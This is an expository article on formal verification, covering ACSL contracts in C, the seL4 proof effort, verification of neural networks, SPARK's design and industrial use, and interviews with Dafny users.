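# Designing programming languages and machine-learning systems so that their behaviour can be proved

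## What it takes to prove something about a program or a neural network

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system behaves as a precise description requires. The system can be a sorting routine, a compiler, an operating system or a neural network. Such a proof covers every input the system could receive, which no amount of testing can do. It is usually expensive, so most software is released without one.

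How much work a proof takes depends largely on the programming language. C, the usual language of operating-system kernels, lets almost any part of a program change almost any piece of memory, so anyone who wants to prove something about a C program has to rule out the harmful changes one at a time. SPARK, Dafny, Rust, Haskell, Lean and Rocq forbid many of those changes from the start, though they differ in what they forbid and in what a programmer can prove as a result. Proving something about a neural network is harder, because training produces its behaviour and nobody writes it down. Several research groups have therefore tried to build learned systems with a structure that makes proof feasible, much as a language designer would.

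### Testing and proof

A test runs a program on one input and compares the outcome with the expected one. A function that finds the largest of three 32-bit integers has 2^96 possible inputs, and a machine that tried a billion per second would need about 2.5 trillion years to try them all. In practice, a tester picks a few dozen. *Static Program Analysis* (Møller and Schwartzbach, 2024) states the usual conclusion that testing may reveal errors but cannot show that there are none. A proof works from the program's text instead of from runs, so it can cover all 2^96 inputs together.

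A proof needs a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program or network must do. Wayne points out in *Why Don't People Use Formal Methods?* that "this function sorts a list" is too vague. Wayne's more precise version is that for any two positions i and j in the output with i < j, the element at i is no larger than the element at j. A function that always returns the empty list also satisfies this, so someone has to notice the gap and add that the output contains the same elements as the input.

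Languages built for proof differ in where they put the specification. In Isabelle, according to Wayne, it is a theorem separate from the code. In SPARK and Dafny it consists of conditions inside the code, and in Rocq (formerly Coq) it is part of a function's type.

### One C function, with everything it needs

In C, a pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and `*out` stands for the memory at the address in `out`. A function receives an array as the address of its first element, so the length has to be passed separately. The function below writes the largest of the `n` integers in the array `a` to `*out`.

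```c
/*@ requires n > 0;
    requires \valid_read(a + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \valid(out);
    requires \separated(out, a + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  *out;
    ensures  \forall integer k; 0 <= k < n ==> *out >= \old(a[k]);
    ensures  \exists integer k; 0 <= k < n &&  *out == \old(a[k]);
*/
void largest(const int *a, int n, int *out)
{
    *out = a[0];
    for (int i = 1; i < n; i++)
        if (a[i] > *out)
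            *out = a[i];
}
```

The comment above the function is its contract, a specification attached to one function: what must hold before the call and what will hold after it. The notation is ACSL, a specification language for C. Prevosto, in *ACSL Mini-Tutorial*, describes the bargain: each caller must make sure that the `requires` conditions hold, and in exchange the function guarantees the `ensures` conditions when it returns. Prevosto works through a close relative of this function, which returns its result instead of writing it through a pointer. The pointer version carries these obligations:

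- The array must not be empty. An empty array has no largest element, and the first line would read memory that does not belong to it.
- Every index must be in range. The caller has to supply `n` readable integers, and `i` has to stay below `n` whenever the loop reads `a[i]`.
- The output pointer must be valid, meaning that it holds the address of memory with room for an integer.
- The output must not overlap the array.
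- The result must be correct: at least as large as every element the array held at the moment of the call, and equal to one of them.
- The function must change nothing except `*out`, and it must finish.

Most people forget the overlap obligation. Suppose the array is [3, 9, 1] and the caller passes the address of its second element as `out`. The first line overwrites the 9 with 3, so the array becomes [3, 3, 1]. The loop then compares 3 with 3 and 1 with 3, changes nothing, and the function returns 3. This is called aliasing, where two names refer to the same memory, so writing through one changes the other. `const` does not prevent this, because it only forbids writes through `a`. A test might also miss the error, because with [9, 3, 1] and the same choice of pointer, the function correctly returns 9.

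A contract would miss this error if it omitted the `\separated` line and its `ensures` lines referred to the array's final values instead of its old ones. The bad call would then satisfy every condition, because 3 is the largest element of [3, 3, 1] and the function wrote only to `*out`. A verifier could correctly prove that the function meets this contract. Prevosto finds a similar gap in a first attempt at the other version, where a function that fills the whole array with zeros and returns zero meets the specification. If the `ensures` lines refer to the old values, the proof fails until the contract includes the `\separated` condition, and every caller must then show that the condition holds.

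Frama-C, a platform for analysing C programs, includes a tool that turns such contracts into formulas. *WP Plug-in Manual* (Baudin, Bobot and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, using {P} s {Q} for the claim that whenever P holds before the statement s, Q holds after it. Given s and Q, the tool computes the weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees Q after s. For the assignment `x = x + 1` and the goal x > 0, it replaces x by x + 1 in the goal and gets x + 1 > 0. The tool works backwards like this from the end of the function to the top, where it gets a condition W. The last step is to prove that the contract's preconditions imply W.

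Backward reasoning cannot step through a loop directly, because the number of passes is not known in advance. The programmer therefore supplies a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. For `largest`, the invariant is that i lies between 1 and n, the array still has its original contents, and `*out` is equal to one of the first i elements and at least as large as all of them. This is true when the loop starts, since i is 1 and `*out` holds the first element. Each pass preserves it, because the function replaces `*out` exactly when the next element is larger. When the loop ends, i equals n, so the invariant gives the postcondition. The proof uses the condition on overlap to show that the array keeps its original contents. Termination needs a separate argument. The loop must end because n − i shrinks with each pass and cannot fall below zero.

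The formulas then go to an SMT solver, a program that decides automatically whether certain logical formulas can be satisfied. To prove that P implies W, the tool checks whether any values make P true and W false. Any such values form a counterexample, and if there are none, the implication holds. On difficult formulas, the solver may stop without an answer. A tool is called an auto-active verifier if the programmer supplies contracts and hints and a solver does the rest of the proof. For a three-line function that swaps two integers, Baudin and colleagues show ten proof goals, all of which the tool proves automatically. They also warn that the tool assumes there are no runtime errors, such as invalid memory accesses, unless the user requests those checks.

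Plain substitution can give the wrong formula when two expressions refer to the same memory, which is called aliasing. If `p` holds the address of `x`, then `x = x + 1` also changes `*p`, but substituting for `x` leaves a goal about `*p` unchanged because `x` doesn't appear in it. Frama-C's tool offers several models of memory to deal with this, and the choice of model limits which C code it can reason about. The simplest model treats each variable as a separate mathematical quantity. It produces easy formulas but cannot represent reads or writes through pointers. The default model handles pointers but not code that reinterprets an integer as raw bytes. An experimental model represents memory byte by byte, but its formulas are very hard to prove.

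### Why every design gives something up

A checker is sound if it never accepts a false claim, though it may reject true ones. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a checker that rejects everything is sound. Ideally, a sound checker would also always give an answer and accept every true claim. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no such checker exists for any property of program behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

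The reason is that, as Alan Turing proved, no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever stop. We could build such an algorithm from a perfect checker for the claim "this program never calls `largest` with an empty array". Given any program that does not use `largest`, we would add a last line that calls it with n = 0. The extended program makes the bad call exactly when the original reaches its end, so we could use the checker to determine whether the original stops.

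None of this prevents a proof about a particular program, and proving `largest` correct is easy. But it does mean that a fully automatic tool must fail on some programs. *Abstract Interpretation*, an introduction to one family of program analyses, lists three ways this can happen: the tool may run forever, be unsound, or raise false alarms about programs that are fine. Wayne describes the same tradeoff in language design, where making a language more expressive makes it harder to prove anything in it, and restricting it makes programs harder to write.

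A designer who insists on soundness must give up something else but can choose what, as `largest` shows. One design forbids any call in which the output might overlap the array. This keeps the check simple and stops the bad call on [3, 9, 1], but it also stops a call where `out` points at the first element, even though that call always gives the right answer. Another design accepts both calls as legal code and makes the programmer write the `\separated` line, the invariant and the other annotations. A third needs no annotations but proves only that the indexes stay in range, not that the answer is the largest element.

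### The price of proof in plain C

The seL4 microkernel is the best-known example of how much work a proof takes when the programming language does little to make it easier. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that runs with full access to the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always follows an abstract specification of the kernel's behaviour. Under their assumptions, this means the kernel never crashes, follows a null pointer or enters an infinite loop, whatever the programs running on it do.

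The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler. Its proof has 200,000 lines and was written in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a system where people write proofs in a formal language and a small trusted program checks each step. The proof took about 20 person-years, about 9 for tools and libraries and 11 for seL4 itself, while designing and coding the kernel took 2.2. The proof-to-code ratio, the number of lines of proof and annotation for each line of code, is about 23. Klein and colleagues expected a second kernel of the same kind to need 6 person-years of proof, and AI-written proofs have since begun to change such estimates. The ratio for seL4 has not fallen. *Verification of the GCC-generated binary of the seL4 microkernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2018) reports more than 500,000 lines of proof for about 10,000 lines of C and assembly.

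The kernel was written in a restricted subset of C. Its developers banned taking the address of a local variable, which ruled out the usual way to call the function above: declare `int m`, then write `largest(a, n, &m)`. Their proofs assumed that local variables don't overlap with the rest of memory, and that assumption fails once code can reach a local variable through a pointer. Instead, they returned results directly where they could and otherwise used pointers to global variables. They also avoided calls through function pointers, `goto`, unions, and `switch` cases that fall through to the next. Because C doesn't fix the order of evaluation within an expression, they had to show that function calls in the same expression had no side effects.

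The kernel's developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a language with much stronger guarantees than C, and based the detailed design on it. They then rewrote it by hand in C because Haskell's runtime system was much bigger than the kernel and would itself have needed verifying. The runtime also depended on garbage collection, the automatic recovery of unused memory, which does not suit real-time systems.

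A better programming language could have saved only part of the effort of verifying the seL4 kernel. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants about the kernel's data, which took 80% of the work in the larger of the two proof stages. Some state that no two kernel objects overlap in memory, or that every pointer leads to an object of the right type. The paper notes that a type-safe language could have guaranteed part of this automatically. But the invariants that took the most effort were particular to seL4's algorithms. For example, if a certain kind of permission to reply to a thread exists, the thread must be waiting for a reply, which no general-purpose language guarantees. Such invariants also make changes laborious. A later feature that touched less than 5% of the code broke several of them, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

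In return, the proof uncovered 144 defects in the C code, in addition to the 16 that student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered before verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were typing mistakes or misreadings of the design, and many could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

A proof means something in practice only if everything in its trusted base is right: the checker, compiler, hardware model and specification. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists its assumptions in unusual detail. They cover about 340 lines of ARM assembly, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the management of the processor's caches, the hardware itself, and the correct behaviour of any device that can write to memory without going through the processor. For some processors, the compiler no longer has to be trusted, because automatic tools check its output against the C code. The logic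 and the proof assistant must also be trusted, though the project considers them the least worrying assumptions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that the checker only has to implement the rules of the logic correctly, whoever or whatever constructs the proof. SMT solvers offer less assurance that they do so, and the seL4 project ranks the ones it uses below its proof assistants.

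Experience supports the list. The seL4 project reports no functional defects in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment, as the theorem predicts. But small defects have appeared in every class of unverified code the kernel relies on, including the start-up code and the assumptions about hardware and compiler.

The specification is the one part of the trusted base that no tool can remove. Klein and colleagues argue that people can examine their specification more easily than the C code, because it is a third of the size and uses simpler concepts. They grant that a cynic could still call their result a proof that the code has the same bugs as the specification. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, doubts that language design can do much more to help people get the specification right, because what makes it right usually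 lies in the world outside the program.

### Claims about neural networks

A feed-forward neural network is a function from lists of numbers to lists of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple operation such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a tiny network that does the job of `largest` for two numbers, and does it exactly:

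max(x, y) = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y) − ReLU(−y)

Bollig sets beside it a network of the same shape whose weights look more like the product of training:

N(x, y) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x + 0.2y) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x + 1.13y) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x − 1.03y) + 0.07

For the inputs (3, 2), (4, 9) and (4, 93), N gives 3.049, 9.026 and 92.79, each within 0.25 of the larger input. A tester who saw only these results might conclude that N is always this accurate, but for (100, 0) it gives 107.9, an error of 7.9.

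A claim that one could prove or refute about such a network has a standard form: for every input x in a set X, the output N(x) lies in a set Y, which may depend on x. For example, the claim that N(x, y) is within 0.25 of the larger number for all x and y between 0 and 100 has this form and is false, but replacing 0.25 with 8 makes it true. Robustness of an image classifier also has this form. X might contain every picture that differs from a given photograph by at most some small amount, and Y every output that keeps the label the same. Fairness, in one of Bollig's formulations, compares two runs of the network, which must give the same decision to two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender.

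Rice's theorem does not prevent an algorithm from deciding properties of a feed-forward ReLU network, because the network has no loops and each ReLU has only two cases. It outputs zero when its input is negative and otherwise passes the input through unchanged, and both cases are linear. Bollig shows that an algorithm can therefore decide any claim about a ReLU network if the claim uses only linear arithmetic and logic. However, the number of cases can double with every neuron, which makes large networks hard to check. The result also assumes exact real arithmetic, whereas actual networks round. Baudin and colleagues call the same idealisation "completely unsound" when their tool applies it to C programs, so a network proof that ignores rounding should include the gap between real and rounded arithmetic in its trusted base.

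Finding the sets is the larger difficulty. Bollig considers a classifier that should recognise dogs. Its specification would need the set of all pixel arrays that show a dog, and anyone who could write down that set would probably not need the network. Wayne describes the same problem for a program meant to tell parks from birds. A person can learn the task from pictures, but a collection of examples does not define the concept. Robustness and fairness can be specified without defining what a dog looks like, but they are correspondingly weak properties, since a network that labels every picture "cat" is perfectly robust.

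The requirement that a language model "behaves well" is even further from having such a form. The input set is easy to define as all texts up to some length, but nobody can write down the output set. Whether an answer is acceptable depends on who is asking, what they intend and what happens afterwards, and no formula over the model's inputs and outputs captures any of these.

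## SPARK, a subset of Ada chosen for proof

SPARK is a subset of the programming language Ada that removes or restricts the features that make proof impractical. The name also covers the proof tools. Ada grew out of US Department of Defense requirements for embedded computers, which run inside larger machines such as aircraft. Every SPARK program is also an Ada program, so a team can build it with an Ada compiler and combine it with ordinary Ada or C.

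A team at the University of Southampton began the work that led to SPARK in the mid-1980s, after modest success with a subset of Pascal. C dominated systems programming at the time, but Chapman, Dross and colleagues (2024), in *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness*, recall that its dependence on pointers seemed to make it impossible for tools to verify. Ada has pointers too, but its programmers need them less, for instance because they can pass a whole array to a function without one. The companies Praxis and Altran UK later developed SPARK, and the software vendor AdaCore now maintains and sells the tools. Employees of these companies wrote most of the published accounts, so reports from customers and outsiders are especially valuable as evidence about cost.

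### What SPARK leaves out of Ada

SPARK's designers wanted a proof to hold whichever compiler built the program and whichever machine ran it. They therefore had to eliminate undefined behaviour, where a program does something the language gives no meaning to, such as reading a variable before it has a value. Ada also leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which it evaluates a call's arguments, and SPARK's rules ensure that these choices never affect the result. AdaCore's *SPARK Reference Manual* notes two remaining gaps: reading an invalid value from an external source, and reinterpreting the bits of one type as another. SPARK excludes backward `goto` statements, objects that run code automatically when created or discarded, and all but a restricted form of concurrent tasks.

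A SPARK function computes a value and changes nothing else. The language guarantees this, whereas the seL4 developers had to prove it for C functions that shared an expression. A solver can then treat a call as a mathematical function of its inputs, and `F (X) + G (X)` has the same value whichever call runs first. However, a function can't return the next item in a queue and also remove it. The programmer has to write a procedure instead, which runs as a separate statement and passes its results back through parameters marked `out`.

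Ada programmers usually declare number types that fit the problem instead of the machine. After the declaration `subtype Count is Integer range 0 .. 100`, the sum of two counts is at most 200, so a solver can prove without further annotation that it does not overflow. Chapman and colleagues call such types critical for keeping false alarms about overflow at an acceptable rate. However, the solver must also prove that every value stored in a `Count` lies between 0 and 100. Ada also lets programmers declare miles and percentages as separate types, and rejects any assignment from one to the other without an explicit conversion. Electronic Design's *Rust and SPARK* (2020), which an AdaCore employee wrote, concedes that these constraints are sometimes pedantic.

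The first part of an Ada package declares what other code may use, and the second, the body, implements it. SPARK programmers put contracts in the first part. When SPARK's proof tool checks a call, it uses only the called function's contract, not its body. This keeps each proof small and lets a team check a design before anyone has written the bodies. But programmers must write a contract that covers everything the callers rely on. For private functions, the tool can substitute the body for the call, but this makes the formulas larger, and the solvers can fail to prove them.

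Until 2019 SPARK had no pointers. Without them, the tool can rule out harmful aliasing by comparing the names in each call. If the C function `largest` were a SPARK procedure, the tool would reject every call whose output is an element of the array, including the harmless call with the first element.

This restriction was acceptable for most embedded programs, but it ruled out lists, trees and any other structure that grows. According to AdaCore's *SPARK 20 Release Notes*, programmers had to write these structures in full Ada and hide them behind an interface. SPARK now allows pointers under an ownership rule taken from Rust, which makes lists and trees possible but still excludes doubly linked lists.

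### The largest element in SPARK

Here is the largest-element function again, first as a declaration with its contract and then as a body. `A'First`, `A'Last` and `A'Range` stand for the first index, the last index and the range between them.

```ada
type Int_Array is array (Positive range <>) of Integer;

function Largest (A : Int_Array) return Integer
with
  Pre  => A'Length > 0,
  Post => (for all K in A'Range => Largest'Result >= A (K))
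          and
          (for some K in A'Range => Largest'Result = A (K));

function Largest (A : Int_Array) return Integer is
   M : Integer := A (A'First);
begin
   for I in A'Range loop
      if A (I) > M then
         M := A (I);
      end if;
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for all K in A'First .. I => M >= A (K));
      pragma Loop_Invariant
        (for some K in A'First .. I => M = A (K));
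   end loop;
   return M;
end Largest;
```

This contract has three clauses, down from seven in C. It needs no condition that the array is readable, because a SPARK array carries its own bounds, and no `assigns` clause, because functions change nothing. The two conditions on the output pointer are gone because the function returns its result directly, which would also have removed them in C. The loop invariant is shorter because a function cannot change this parameter, so there is no need to state that the array keeps its contents. Termination needs no argument either, since an Ada `for` loop runs over a range that is fixed when the loop starts.

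The SPARK tool, GNATprove, translates the program and its contracts into Why3, an intermediate language for verification, and generates formulas called verification conditions. Write f and l for the first and last index, a(k) for the element at k, and m for the value of M. The first loop invariant and the first half of the postcondition then give three conditions:

1. On the first pass, m = a(f), so m ≥ a(k) for every k from f to f.
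2. If m ≥ a(k) for every k from f to i, and m′ is the larger of m and a(i + 1), then m′ ≥ a(k) for every k from f to i + 1.
3. If m ≥ a(k) for every k from f to l, then m is at least as large as every element of the array.

To prove condition 2, a solver looks for a counterexample, meaning a k between f and i + 1 for which a(k) is larger than m′. If k is at most i, then m′ ≥ m ≥ a(k). If k is i + 1, then m′ ≥ a(i + 1) by the definition of m′. So there is no counterexample, and the condition holds.

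GNATprove also generates a condition for every operation that could fail while the program runs. Reading `A (A'First)` is safe only if the array has an element, which the precondition guarantees. These checks catch cases few programmers would think of. For example, starting the loop at `A'First + 1` would save a comparison, but the addition overflows if the array's only index is the largest possible integer.

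The tool mostly relies on three SMT solvers and one solver of another kind. Chapman and colleagues report that most conditions can be proved by more than one solver, but that a small percentage can typically be proved by only one. In a large project, that percentage can amount to thousands of conditions.

### Executable contracts and ghost code

The C contract for `largest` sits in a comment, which a C compiler ignores. SPARK's contracts also began as special comments, but since SPARK 2014, a redesign based on Ada 2012, they have been ordinary Ada expressions. A compiler can turn them into checks that run with the program, so a tester who calls `Largest` with an empty array gets an error at the call. According to AdaCore's manual, when a contract fails in a test, the contract is wrong about as often as the code. Running contracts is therefore one of the few practical ways to find errors in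 a specification.

Executable contracts also help when proved code interacts with other code. If a SPARK procedure calls a C function, GNATprove can prove that the precondition holds, but it cannot show that the C code satisfies the postcondition. Marko Mitic of the chip maker NVIDIA, quoted in Bristol's *Proving Safety at Scale*, says that a team has to test the postcondition instead. AdaCore warns in its manual that such a test will not detect whether the function also changes a variable that the postcondition does not mention.

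Contracts can be executed like other code, so they can also cause run-time errors. The manual gives the example `X = (Y + Z) / 100`. If Y and Z are large, their sum overflows even though the final result would fit, so the tool cannot prove the contract safe. The programmer has to rewrite the expression with a library of unbounded integers, which makes it longer and harder to read.

Sometimes a proof needs information that the program itself does not keep. The second invariant of `Largest` states that M equals some element seen so far, but not which one. Claims of this kind are hard for solvers because they have to guess a suitable value. The programmer can help by recording the position in an extra variable:

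```ada
Where : Positive := A'First with Ghost;
```

Whenever the loop updates M, it also sets `Where := I`. The invariant can then state that `Where` lies between `A'First` and `I` and that M equals `A (Where)`. The word `Ghost` marks the variable as ghost code, which exists only for the proof. The compiler deletes ghost code from the finished program. GNATprove checks that ghost code cannot change any ordinary variable, so its proofs still hold after the deletion.

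`Largest` is simple enough that solvers may not need this help, but harder programs need a lot of it. Chapman and colleagues report as much ghost code as ordinary code for a sorting algorithm. A library of red-black trees, which keep data sorted as it changes, needed five times as much ghost code as ordinary code, and contracts twice the size of the ordinary code. That makes about seven lines of annotation per line of code, compared with 23 for seL4, though a tree library is much simpler to verify than a kernel. These proofs can also break when the code or the tool changes.

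### Choosing how much to prove

Few teams could annotate a whole product that heavily, so SPARK lets them choose a level of assurance for each part of a program. *Climbing the Software Assurance Ladder* (Dross, Foliard and colleagues, 2019) describes five levels, which AdaCore worked out with the defence and electronics company Thales. Each level includes the ones below it.

| Level | What it establishes | Main work for the programmer |
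|---|---|---|
| Stone | The code keeps to the SPARK subset | Rewriting or isolating forbidden features |
| Bronze | No reads of uninitialised variables, no harmful aliasing | Little, since the analysis is automatic |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflow or an index out of range | Ranges, preconditions and some loop invariants |
| Gold | Selected key properties hold | Contracts and loop invariants for those properties |
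| Platinum | The code meets a complete specification of its behaviour | Full contracts and often much ghost code |

`Largest` needs only its precondition to reach the Silver level, because the tool can then prove that every index is in range. But a faulty version that always returned the first element would also reach Silver. The postcondition and loop invariants are needed to rule out that version, and they bring the function to Platinum.

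Altran UK uses Silver by default. Dross and colleagues report that the company considers Platinum only for the two highest of the standard safety levels, and even there, testing may be enough. It recommends Gold for properties that are easy to prove but hard to test, such as that a lift never moves with its doors open. One program can mix levels. SHOLIS, which advises a ship's crew on whether helicopters can operate safely, has full functional proofs for its most critical parts and Silver for the rest. Contracts list which global data each part may use, which ensures that the less critical parts cannot interfere with the most critical ones.

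Thales tried the levels on its own software in 2016 and 2017, with engineers who knew Ada but not formal methods. One group had two days of training and 20 days of consulting, and the other taught itself with online support. AdaCore employees helped to write up the results, but the paper includes the failures:

- In a control system of 70,000 lines, engineers picked out the 7,000 that governed its main states. They reached Silver in less than a person-day and wrote contracts for the safety properties in less than another. The tool then proved the properties without loop invariants or hints.
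- For a code generator that Thales had used for 15 years, Silver took less than half a person-day for a few hundred lines. Proving one property about buffer overflows took two more person-days and removed a weakness that tests had not exposed.
- Engineers had five person-days to bring an application of about 300,000 lines to Stone and did not finish, because there was so much code. Pointers were the most prominent of the forbidden features they had to replace.
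- An experienced engineer set up tests for a numerical procedure of fewer than ten lines in under an hour. Writing contracts for it took about ten times as long.

The numerical procedure shows why arithmetic with rounding is hard to verify. The first postcondition was that a time value always increases. This is false for very large numbers, because rounding can leave them unchanged after a small addition. The engineer weakened the claim to "does not decrease", but even that did not follow from the precondition, which did not specify how two of the inputs compared in size. Thales decided not to attempt Gold for numerical code in the near future.

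### Industrial use

The Eurofighter Typhoon programme chose SPARK in the early 1990s for all its "Risk Class 1" systems. Solvers and computers were too weak for large proofs, so the programme at first used only the language subset and information-flow analysis, which traces the inputs that can influence each output. AdaCore's case study on the manufacturer BAE Systems gives 1.5 million lines of code for the aircraft's first production batch and more than 500 developers. These figures cover all the Ada code, only part of which was SPARK.

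Even the lower levels can recover their cost in critical software, where testing is very expensive. Amey's *Correctness by Construction* cites a common estimate that meeting the strictest level of the civil avionics standard makes development five times as costly, largely because of its test coverage requirement. Lockheed wrote about 80% of the core mission-computer software for its C-130J transport aircraft in SPARK and reported saving 80% of its expected budget for those coverage tests. Chapman, who then worked for Praxis, notes in *Industrial Experience with SPARK* that the project used only flow analysis before testing, and credits part of the saving to Lockheed's mature processes and formal requirements.

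The best figures on automatic proof come from iFACTS, a system that helps British air traffic controllers predict flight paths and conflicts. It has more than 200,000 lines of SPARK at the Silver level. Chapman (2015) gave a breakdown of its 152,927 verification conditions in a mailing-list post (*systemsafety Digest, Vol 34, Issue 16*). The proof tool proved 151,026, or 98.8%, without help. It proved another 1,701 after engineers supplied extra rules, and people reviewed the remaining 200 by hand.

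Automation has improved since the first large proofs, but it is not clear how much human effort this saves. In the 1990s, the SHOLIS team worked through about 9,000 conditions, and the original run took weeks and left 2,200 unproved. Grazebrook, an engineer at Airbus, quotes a later test in which a 2013 computer repeated the whole proof in about 11 minutes and left 440 unproved (*systemsafety Digest, Vol 44, Issue 32*, 2016). Grazebrook objects that this does not measure the really time-consuming part, the human effort needed to produce working software.

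When a team adopts SPARK also matters. Chapman describes a control-system project whose team planned to write and test the code first and convert it to SPARK afterwards. Their code generator had made all data global and broken several of SPARK's rules, so engineers had to change the code late, progress slowed, and the finished system did not meet its requirements. In *Development and Verification of a Flight Stack for a High-Altitude Glider* (2017), Becker, Regnath and Chakraborty of the Technical University of Munich describe how they chose instead to run SPARK's analysis early and continuously as they built the flight software for an unmanned glider.

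NVIDIA is the best-documented recent user of SPARK. In late 2018, a small team there converted nearly all the code of two security-critical programs from C to SPARK in three months. The company had five developers trained in SPARK at the end of that year and more than fifty by the second quarter of 2022, by which time it had replaced AdaCore's courses with its own. NVIDIA uses SPARK mainly for small pieces of firmware, the software built into a chip, such as the code that checks that the rest of the firmware is authentic before it runs. Some components are proved only to be free of run-time errors, while parts of an operating-system kernel also have functional proofs.

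AdaCore's *NVIDIA* is a promotional case study based on interviews with satisfied customers. In it, James Xu, a security manager, says he had expected development to take twice as long as in C, but calls the actual delay "a minor annoyance" for small, well-isolated components. Cameron Buschardt, an engineer, compared new SPARK modules with their C equivalents and found almost identical machine code and no difference in speed. The proofs had made run-time checks unnecessary. He also described early attempts to prove non-trivial algorithms as "disastrous".

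In 2025 NVIDIA and AdaCore published a process for using SPARK under ISO 26262, the safety standard for car electronics. The process lets a team prove some parts of a component and test others, and the document lists the assumptions under which GNATprove is sound. It excludes components that mix Ada with C or assembly language and does not cover concurrency.

NVIDIA also employs security researchers to break into its products, and their results are a better test than the interviews. They found no vulnerabilities in one piece of SPARK firmware, but found one in the specification of the processor it ran on. In 2022 they compared three SPARK projects with six in C or C++. Moy's *When Formal Verification with SPARK is the Strongest Link*, written for AdaCore, reports that they found fewer security bugs in the SPARK projects, and that those bugs were deeper, in the design or in the interface between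 software and hardware. Nine projects are a small sample, and the teams had not chosen their languages at random. *Exploitation in the era of formal verification*, by the researchers themselves, Zabrocki and Tereshkin, announced real vulnerabilities in formally proven software and a working exploit for one of them.

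## Dafny and what engineers report about working with a verifier

Rustan Leino, then at Microsoft Research, designed Dafny from scratch, together with its verifier, whereas SPARK is a subset of an older language. Leino and Wüstholz call Dafny a programming language, verifier and proof assistant in *The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (2014). To run a Dafny program, a developer translates it into Java, C#, Go or another ordinary language. The translator leaves out the ghost code and proofs.

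Dafny resembles Java, with loops, classes and objects, but some of its features exist mainly to support proof. The type `int` represents the mathematical integers, so a sum cannot overflow. Programmers who want machine integers declare a bounded type. As in SPARK, functions only compute a value, while Dafny's procedures, called methods, may also change memory. Dafny permits aliasing, but each method has a `modifies` clause that lists the existing objects it may change, like `assigns` in the C contract. A Dafny version of `largest` would list nothing, which guarantees that the array keeps its contents.

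### A true postcondition that fails

Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, give an example from an experienced user who had watched a beginner struggle with it:

```dafny
method applyDiscount(x: real, percent: real) returns (res: real)
  requires 0.0 <= x
  requires 0.0 <= percent
  requires percent <= 100.0
  ensures  0.0 <= res
{
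  var factor := percent / 100.0;
  assert 0.0 <= factor <= 1.0;
  res := x * factor;
}
```

The postcondition is true. Neither `x` nor `factor` is negative, so their product isn't either, and Dafny's `real` numbers are exact, so there is no rounding error. But Dafny reports that it could not prove `0.0 <= res` and doesn't explain why. The beginner suspected that the verifier hadn't worked out the range of `factor`, so they added the `assert` line. Dafny proved that line but still reported the original error.

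The actual problem is the multiplication. Solvers have reliable methods for linear arithmetic, which allows multiplication by constants but not of one unknown by another. Dividing `percent` by 100 is linear, but `x * factor` is not, so the solver falls back on heuristics, which fail here. The programmer has to add the missing fact before the last line:

```dafny
assert 0.0 <= x && 0.0 <= factor ==> 0.0 <= x * factor;
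```

This hint adds no new assumption, because Dafny must prove every assertion. It proves this one, and the postcondition follows.

The contract is also too weak. The proof never uses the condition that `percent` is at most 100, and the experienced user treats an unused precondition as a sign that the postcondition is too weak. A method that always returned zero would satisfy this postcondition. The contract does not specify whether the result is the amount to take off or the new price. For a price of 50 and a discount of 20%, the method returns 10, and a caller who expected 40 would get no warning.

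### Interviews with fourteen users

Mugnier and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, interviewed 14 people between September 2024 and March 2025. They recruited participants through Dafny's maintainers, personal contacts and recommendations from other participants, and required each to have worked on a Dafny project of more than 500 lines. Eight participants had at least ten years of experience. The participants' projects included distributed systems, cryptography, file storage and a blockchain, and several exceeded 10,000 lines.

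Each interview lasted about an hour and followed the stages of a software project, from planning to maintenance. The researchers used grounded theory, a method that builds its categories from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They divided the transcripts into 1,081 segments, labelled them with 325 codes and grouped these into six themes. They stopped recruiting when new participants began to repeat what earlier ones had said.

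Participants who came from formal methods found Dafny simple, and when a proof failed they wanted to find the root cause. Those who came from software engineering said it was hard to learn, and they preferred a suggested fix that let them move on. In code review, the formal-methods group concentrated on specifications, while the engineers concentrated on the executable code.

The sample leaves out complete beginners and probably most people who tried Dafny and gave up, so the study may understate how hard Dafny is to use. The sample includes only two women. One researcher coded all the interviews, which rely on participants' memories. The study is therefore good evidence of which problems occur in large projects, but not of how common they are.

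### Finding out why a proof failed

When Dafny rejects a proof, either the claim is false or the solver has failed to prove a true one. The error message shows where the proof failed but not which of these happened. All 14 participants investigated by adding assertions, much as a programmer adds breakpoints when debugging. One participant also used `assume`, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. If the error disappears, the proof lacked that statement, and the programmer then has to prove it.

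Two professors in the study attributed the difficulty to hidden information. Rocq and Lean show the facts available at each step of a proof, whereas Dafny users have to keep track of them in their heads. One of the professors once needed about 50 assertions at a single point. Dafny can produce counterexamples, but only one participant reported using them, and that participant found it hard to tell real ones from those that arose only because the solver lacked information.

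In 2014, Leino and Wüstholz named poor support for understanding verification failures as a problem. Researchers are still working on it. *The Design of an Interactive Proof Mode for Dafny* (2025) and an environment called DIVE both aim to let users work on the proof as well as the source code.

### Proofs that stop working

A proof is brittle if a trivial or unrelated change can make it fail. Participants had seen proofs break after they added one element to a program's state, updated Dafny or its solver, or moved to another computer. One described a month-long "major refactoring" to deal with the problem. Three participants had never encountered a brittle proof, probably because their proofs were simple.

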